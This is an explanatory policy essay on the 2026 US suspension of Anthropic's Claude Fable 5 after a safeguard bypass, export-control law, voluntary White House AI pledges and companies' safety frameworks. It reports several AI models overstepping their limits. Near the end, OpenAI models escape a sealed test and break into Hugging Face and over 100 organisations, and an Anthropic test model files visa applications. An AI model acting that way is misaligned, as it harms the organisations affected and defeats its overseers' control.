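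The government could still argue that one bypass makes others more likely. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a range of dangerous behaviour, though none had been found so far. On that view, a short suspension while experts investigate is a reasonable precaution even if the first report proves harmless. But the same reasoning applies to any hosted model with comparable skills, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on Anthropic's competitors.

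During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. Supporters of the order can cite the classifier as a result of it. But if the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, users lost something useful and the public gained little protection.

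Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Kessler named CAISI as the office responsible for such work when he told Congress about the government's assessment. Unless CAISI publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether it supported the order, changed its view or was describing something else.

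The order also followed months of hostility between the Trump administration and Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

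### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the order, Trump had chosen a gentler approach. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models. The agencies would first develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would then use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

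A developer could choose to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The developer and the government could also choose those partners together, a process similar to Anthropic's selection of the first Mythos Preview users, which it made alone. Trump's order says this section does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Lutnick relied on a different law when he demanded that Anthropic obtain a licence. His demand therefore did not contradict the order's text, but it undermined the promise the order seemed to make to developers.

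At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the system. A voluntary review backed by that threat is no longer pure self-regulation. It is also much less predictable than external rules, because no published standard specifies when the government will act. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

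When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely with the government by giving it earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, providing staff to help with testing, and warning it quickly about serious bypasses. It also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that the industry score each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that prompted the order would score very low on added ability. A shared scale could help a government decide when to step in, but companies would be writing the standard for judging their own failures. Anthropic also wanted a law giving the government power to block unsafe releases under clear rules.

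### Why an open model would have escaped

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, American export rules generally do not cover unclassified technology or software that has been published, which includes posting it on the internet for anyone to download. A neighbouring provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

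OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 would qualify for the exemption, and so would an open model's weights once they are online. Fable 5's weights did not qualify because they had never been public. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for the software because so many people had used it, but the exemption seems a poor fit for a product that people can only reach through its maker's servers.

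The government also treated open and closed models differently when it first tried to control weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, and it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason for this difference in treatment that nobody can contain weights worldwide once they are published.

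As a result, a developer who keeps control of a model, watches for misuse and can correct mistakes is easier to restrict than one who gives the model away. Since 2020 the exemption has not covered certain files for making firearms that are posted online, so the government could try to exclude dangerous weights as well. It might also send a letter to an American developer before the developer releases a model's weights. Neither step would recall existing copies or bind a company in China, and both would probably start a free speech fight like the one over encryption in the 1990s.

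At that time the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so anyone could legally send it overseas, where readers could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

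The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court because they required him to get a licence before publishing his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with him that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government greatly loosened the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place.

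Open-weight models resemble PGP in that a single published copy is enough to defeat the control. The legal comparison is weaker because a court might not treat a model's weights as speech. People read source code to understand how a program works, but a file of several hundred billion numbers means nothing to a human reader. The comparison largely fails for a hosted model like Fable 5, because its users could copy only its answers, whereas PGP's users had the entire program.

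In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, uses the example of encryption to argue more broadly that strict American controls encourage buyers to switch to foreign products and other countries to develop them. But he adds that loose controls help America's adversaries, and he sees no clear way out of the dilemma.

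On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. It would cover a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface.

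| Measure | Foreigners' use of a hosted model | Sending closed weights abroad | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on weights, January 2025 (abandoned) | Not covered | Licence for the largest models | Exempt |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence | Licence | Exempt under the general rules |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Not covered | Covered for listed technologies | Exempt |

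China's draft therefore does not restrict the one thing that the American order stopped. It may have more effect on future open releases, for which it proposes a simplified licence. Officials could use that licence to examine weights before publication, which is the only time a refusal would work. But the commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so officials may seldom refuse.

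### What remained available

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this release, and new models from Rio de Janeiro's city government and the Japanese company Sakana, as responses to the order. Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the order, but it advertised access without borders, and any foreigner who had just lost Fable 5 could download the model. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models in hacking, and it did not refuse to help with attacks.

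Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that withholding American models drives customers to Chinese ones. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as price, because the order came late in the period and lasted less than three weeks. They also go too far in claiming that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models. Many of those engineers were born abroad, but the rules do not count citizens or permanent residents as foreign. Locking out a smaller group could still matter if it included the people needed to repair the safeguards.

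The order could have contained a dangerous capability only where Anthropic's models were still ahead of others. Mythos 5 was probably more dangerous than any open model in June, but Anthropic had already limited it to vetted partners, who also lost access under the suspension. The model that worried Amazon's researchers was no better at the reported task than several models that stayed online.

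## Company pledges to the White House, 2023 and 2026

On 29 September 2026, three months after the US government let Claude Fable 5 back online, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord that leaves the companies to check their own models. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

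Seven AI companies had already agreed to eight voluntary commitments under President Biden in July 2023, and nine more joined later. Neither the 2023 pledges nor the 2026 ones carried a penalty for breaking them, so they offer some evidence of what companies do when nobody can force them to comply.

### The case for each side

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the people who build a model understand it best and can act fastest. A developer can change the filters on a hosted model within days or weeks, as Anthropic did during the June dispute, while Congress can take years to change a law. A company can also apply one rule to its users in every country. And it has a financial reason to be careful, because a disaster involving its models could destroy much of its value. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according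 to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

They also worry that lawmakers will write bad rules and then fail to repeal them. The 2023 commitments show how quickly a definition can become outdated. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Two months later the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. It didn't need a vote because the commitments were not law. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point in 2026, when he said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas of an earlier House task force on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

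The libertarian Cato Institute is on this side. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, its policy analyst Londono (2026) called the September accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

Supporters of external rules reply that much of the harm falls on people who neither own the company nor use its product. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested them. Outsiders also can't check what a company says about itself. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings because the newspaper had seen company emails. People also have no vote on a company's rules, whereas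 they can vote against legislators who pass a law they dislike.

Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks to Americans. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had already called in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023) for a specialised federal agency.

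Some of the most effective witnesses for this view come from social media. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, told a Senate subcommittee in 2021 that the company had repeatedly put its profits ahead of users' safety. She brought internal research on harm to teenagers that Facebook had not published. Her evidence concerned a different technology, but it bears directly on the claim that companies are the best regulators because they know more than outsiders.

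A company can drop a rule as fast as it can adopt one. But governments also make mistakes, and the June order against Fable 5 was arguably one.

### Why a careful company may still cut corners

An example with invented numbers makes the argument about competition easier to judge. Suppose two companies are each about to release a new model. Each can test its model fully or cut corners and launch early. The profits below are in billions of dollars.

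| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| A cuts corners | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

Each company earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners, so both prefer a careful industry. But whatever B does, A earns more by cutting corners. It earns 5 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of nothing if B cuts corners. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn 1 each. A chief executive could therefore sincerely tell the president that the whole industry should be more careful, and still tell the company's own engineers to hurry.

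A penalty can change the choice. If a regulator catches a company that cuts corners with probability p and fines it F, cutting corners costs pF on average. Being careful then pays more, whatever the other company does, if

5 − pF < 3 and 1 − pF < 0

The first condition is harder to meet, so pF must exceed 2. The fine must be more than $4 billion if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and more than $20 billion if they catch one in ten. If nobody inspects, no fine is large enough, so a law that only threatens punishment may do little.

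The companies might also manage without a fine. Suppose customers abandon a careless company so readily that jumping ahead of a careful rival earns it 2 instead of 5. Being careful is then the best response to a careful rival, though still a poor response to a careless one. Each company only needs to know that the other is keeping its word, so a voluntary pledge with credible outside checks could be enough.

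The same two companies will probably also meet again. Let d be the chance that the contest continues for another round, and suppose that each company stays careful until the other cheats, after which both cut corners for good. A company that stays careful can expect 3/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Staying careful pays at least as well when

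3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2

So rivals can keep a bargain without a regulator if they expect to go on competing and would notice a breach. The bargain gets weaker if one of them thinks a lead of a few months could settle the race, because that lowers d, or if cheating happens during private testing, where the rival can't see it.

These calculations leave out harm to anyone outside the companies. If an early launch does $10 billion of damage to other people, the companies' profits in the table stay the same unless the victims can make them pay. Pascal's call for liability would in effect deduct that damage from their profits. Existing law may already do some of this. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, brought under California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defence.

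### The 2023 commitments

The White House announced the first seven signatories on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) said the commitments were meant to ensure that AI products were safe before release. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody has cancelled the commitments, although Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

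Wang and colleagues examined how far the 16 companies could show that they had kept their promises. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect threats from its own staff and whether it reported the limits of its models. They searched each company's papers, blog posts and policies, with some help from an AI search tool, and counted only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator these documents showed it had met, and zero for each of the others.

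The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for individual commitments varied far more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
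| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Have internal and external testers attack the models to find dangers | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

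The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. Its introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero for the security of their model weights, which gives an average of 17 per cent. The detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent, still a low score.

A company could have scored low and still kept its commitments. Only one of the eight, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, so a company that met the other seven in private would have scored zero on them. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of the protections could help someone steal the weights. Some zeros also mean little because the commitment hardly applied, as with weight security at Meta and Stability AI, which publish the weights of their best-known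 models. But for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company had found something it could safely publish, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The scoring was lenient in other ways. Companies that made no sound or images got full credit for marking AI-generated content, because they had nothing to mark. Leaving out that commitment would lower the overall average from 53 to about 47 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

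The two researchers who scored the companies initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions and settled the other 117 with their colleagues. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a general commitment to "protecting children". If two careful readers of the same documents disagree about a quarter of the time, a company can easily argue that it has complied.

The scores fit the payoff table quite well. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

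Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments. If so, the scores reflect existing practices more than the effect of signing. No one scored the companies before July 2023, so the effect of the commitments is unknown.

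The researchers recommended that future commitments state what counts as success, suit each company's role and make companies publish evidence of what they have done. They suggested a report six months after signing.

### The accord of September 2026

The 2026 accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models hacked into systems they were not supposed to access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most powerful models. Trump rejected that idea on the day of the signing and said he would never stifle the technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

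Reports give the accord two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes the text at length, gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Duball. Basu calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as does Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

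Besides Trump, the signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. All these companies except Musk's had also made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the accord, but neither company signed.

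The document has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It sets out four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and use. It looks for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems. (Alignment means that a model does what its developers intend.)
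2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Banks and other large companies organise their checks in a similar way. The layers make sense because each group watches the one before it, and the last two should be less eager to launch the product than its developers are. If an executive doesn't act on an engineer's warning, as reportedly happened at OpenAI, a board committee that expects such warnings might.

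But all four layers are inside the company or work for it. The accord sets no penalties or timetable, names no enforcer, and does not require companies to publish their audits. It says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, since in 2023 nobody had the job of checking whether a company did what it had promised. But it drops the commitments to report publicly, share information with governments and reward outsiders who find flaws, all of which gave people outside a company some way to judge it. It also adds less to existing practice than it seems to, because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already doing some of what they pledged or had promised to do it. Wang and colleagues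 had found evidence of outside testing at all five companies that signed both pledges, although testing a model for dangers is a narrower task than auditing a company's controls.

The companies' promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, which can include breaking a public promise about its product. However, Duball notes that Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. A breach would also be harder to prove when the promise is loose. For example, a company that hired a friendly auditor and gave it a week could plausibly claim to have kept this one.

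Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that companies need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the hacking incidents. The people who signed the accord also disagreed about its purpose. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which makes it sound more like a final arrangement.

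### Ten weeks later

The administration set up a task force to oversee the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It took its first action within two weeks. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this came after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning uses stronger language than the accord, which gives the task force no means to punish a company that fails to report an incident.

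On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
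| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The dates address one criticism of the accord, and they came sooner than legislation usually does. But they are still voluntary and mostly cover preparatory steps. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies have to announce only their timetable for technical controls, so outsiders may have trouble telling whether a company has met its other commitments.

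Much depends on the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careful ones otherwise lose business to careless ones. He has an interest in such rules, which could help firms like his, but the problem he describes is the same one developers face in the two-company table. Clients choose their auditors and may prefer those who are quick and agreeable.

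An experiment with factories in India supports him. In the state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared this system with a new one, tried on a random group of factories. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, so the auditors did not depend on the factory for the job. A second team repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging whether a company's AI controls work, so an AI auditor has more room to please the client.

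The six companies could copy much of this without a new law by paying into a joint fund and letting the task force assign the auditors.

### What the companies want from government

Five large developers have taken rather different positions on external rules.

Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has asked for the most regulation. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that the law should require government tests of the most advanced models before release. It calls for graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human involvement, to prevent them from building ever more capable successors without meaningful oversight. It also asks Congress to give the government powers in advance to deal with other dangerous capabilities. These powers would start with demands for information and could extend to limits on computing power or "stronger public control". Companies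 that sell large amounts of computing power, or special access to risky capabilities, would have to find out who their customers are.

Anthropic signed the accord but had asked in the summer for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear rules. Amodei said after the signing that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield companies from state laws, and Google asked for a single national framework to replace differing state rules. In September 2026 Altman told CNBC that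 OpenAI was "pacing" its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model, a promise about the company's own conduct rather than a request for a law.

Meta has relied most openly on self-regulation. In 2025 it set up political groups to support state candidates who favoured light AI rules. In 2026 Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the accord. Stan reports that the idea came from a conversation with Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft before the White House lunch while Huang gathered support.

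| Company | Signed the 2026 accord | Main request to government |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No | Compulsory government tests before release |
| Anthropic | Yes | Power to block unsafe releases under clear rules |
| OpenAI | Yes | Federal partnership instead of state laws (2025) |
| Google | Yes | One national framework instead of state laws (2025) |
| Meta | Yes | Voluntary checks, with law as a later possibility |

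Critics of both approaches say that large companies want the rules that suit them. Economists have long observed that an established company may welcome regulation if it can afford the lawyers and its smaller rivals can't. Each position in the table fits the company's business to some extent. Microsoft rents out computing power, and checks on customers would cost it less per sale than they would cost a small cloud company. Anthropic sells hosted models, and a test before release would be a greater burden on developers who publish their weights and can't recall them. Meta was writing the accord that it would have had to follow.

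The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to the few most advanced models, because a start-up with a modest model would not have to follow them. Some requests would also hurt the companies that made them. Anthropic asked for a law that would allow orders like the one that had just shut down its best product. Microsoft's proposal could delay its own future models and those it sells for others.

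The differences between the five also count against the idea of a single industry plot. If regulation only protected large companies, Meta and Google would presumably want as much of it as Microsoft does. The charge of protecting large companies also applies more strongly to self-regulation than to law, because a company that writes its own rules doesn't need to lobby anyone. The useful details to check in a rule are who sets the standard, who is exempt, and whether a small company could meet it. Microsoft wants governments to build on the standards industry is already developing but to keep the final decisions. How much that protects the public would depend on whether officials have the expertise to overrule the companies that wrote the first version.

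### When self-regulation has worked

American nuclear utilities are the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that competitive, secretive companies accepted this because another bad accident at any one plant could have turned the public against all of them. The institute's inspectors were nuclear specialists, and executives were told in front of their peers how their plants compared with everyone else's.

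Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company replaced its top executives only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. The institute could persuade most utilities partly because they knew the commission could shut their plants too.

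The chemical industry's promises initially had weaker backing. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care. At first, it had neither independent inspections nor real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Companies could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The industry later made outside certification a condition of membership.

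AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's advantages. Only a few companies work at the frontier, they understand one another's technology, and a serious accident at one would probably lead to rules for all of them. The September accord came after incidents at some of the companies had alarmed the public about the whole industry.

The main disadvantage AI companies have compared with the nuclear utilities of the 1980s is competition. Most of those utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons. AI companies sell similar products to the same people and release new models every few weeks, so a safety check that delays a launch by a month costs them far more than it would have cost a utility.

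The accord also lacks a link between private inspectors and government authority. The nuclear institute kept its findings from the public but shared safety information with the federal regulator in confidence. No published standard connects the new AI audits to the power that the US government used against Fable 5 in June. An auditor who finds a serious failure must report it to the company's board but is not required to tell anyone else.

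## OpenAI's 2026 pause and the companies' own rules for stopping

The September accord calls for AI companies to monitor their models but does not oblige them to stop if they find something alarming. Some companies had already promised to stop in a safety framework, a published statement of which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. A promise to stop is the most demanding kind of self-regulation, because the company gives up time and money while its rivals carry on. OpenAI had to decide what its own promise required in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems and its next model had apparently reached the highest danger level in its framework.

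### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI lists a danger only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, go beyond what people could do without frontier AI, and cause harm too sudden or lasting to repair.

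Each danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

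OpenAI first runs automated tests, having chosen in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can ask experts or outside evaluators to examine the model more closely. It also relies on "holistic judgment", so the scores alone do not determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

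A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, since someone could steal it or it could cause harm by itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a committee of the board, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

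### From promises to conditions

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It used four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI wrote that a model "can be developed further" only if its risk is high or lower with safeguards in place. Even above that level, work to make the model safer could continue. OpenAI called pausing a "last resort". Its board could reverse the leadership's decisions.

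In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The older rule made further development depend on how dangerous the model still was. Read literally, the newer rule lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if they are not yet in place, although another passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI discussion forum, complained that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical models.

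OpenAI also loosened its promise of outside checks. In 2023 it said independent auditors would check its test results. In 2025 it said it would work with outside evaluators if it thought a release warranted deeper testing and if suitable ones were available. But at least one change made the framework stricter. In 2023, a model's ability to find unknown flaws counted as critical only if it could do so "across all software projects", which perhaps no model ever will. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to meet, so the stopping rule applies sooner.

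The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

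This clause is reasonable in one respect: if criminals can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict rules at OpenAI inconvenience honest users and protect few people. But companies could use one another's carelessness as an excuse to weaken their own safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a comparable model at 3. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 4 but not to 3. The rival is already below OpenAI and could not use the same clause to go lower, so the two would not push each other down to zero. But if a third developer released a comparable model at 1, both could drop to 2. The least careful company able to build such a model would in effect set the standard for the others. Open-weight models with weak refusals are only months behind the frontier, so such a company might appear soon.

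Anthropic used a similar argument to abandon its own promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that "if one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others continued without them, the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This fits Anthropic's request a few months later for a law to block unsafe releases, since a law would also bind its competitors.

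Google DeepMind never promised quite as much. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, it would pause deployment or development or take other precautions. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| Company | First promise | Later version |
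|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if abilities outgrow control (2023) | No promise to pause regardless of what others do (2026) |
| OpenAI | Develop further only if the remaining risk is high or lower (2023) | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards; may adjust them to a rival's (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Hold deployment or development, or take other precautions (2024) | Measures may depend on what other developers do (2025) |

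All three companies therefore made their promises depend more on what their competitors did as the models became more capable. They may have been right that it does little good for one company to stop while others continue. But the public cannot count on a promise that lapses when rivals behave badly, since that is one of the main situations in which the promise is needed.

### The intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test meant to be sealed off from the internet and carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models that summer, but only OpenAI's had escaped from a sealed test.

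OpenAI then searched its records of agent activity back to January and found more incidents. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the Australian government learned from OpenAI that its national health-care system had been breached 84 days earlier. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

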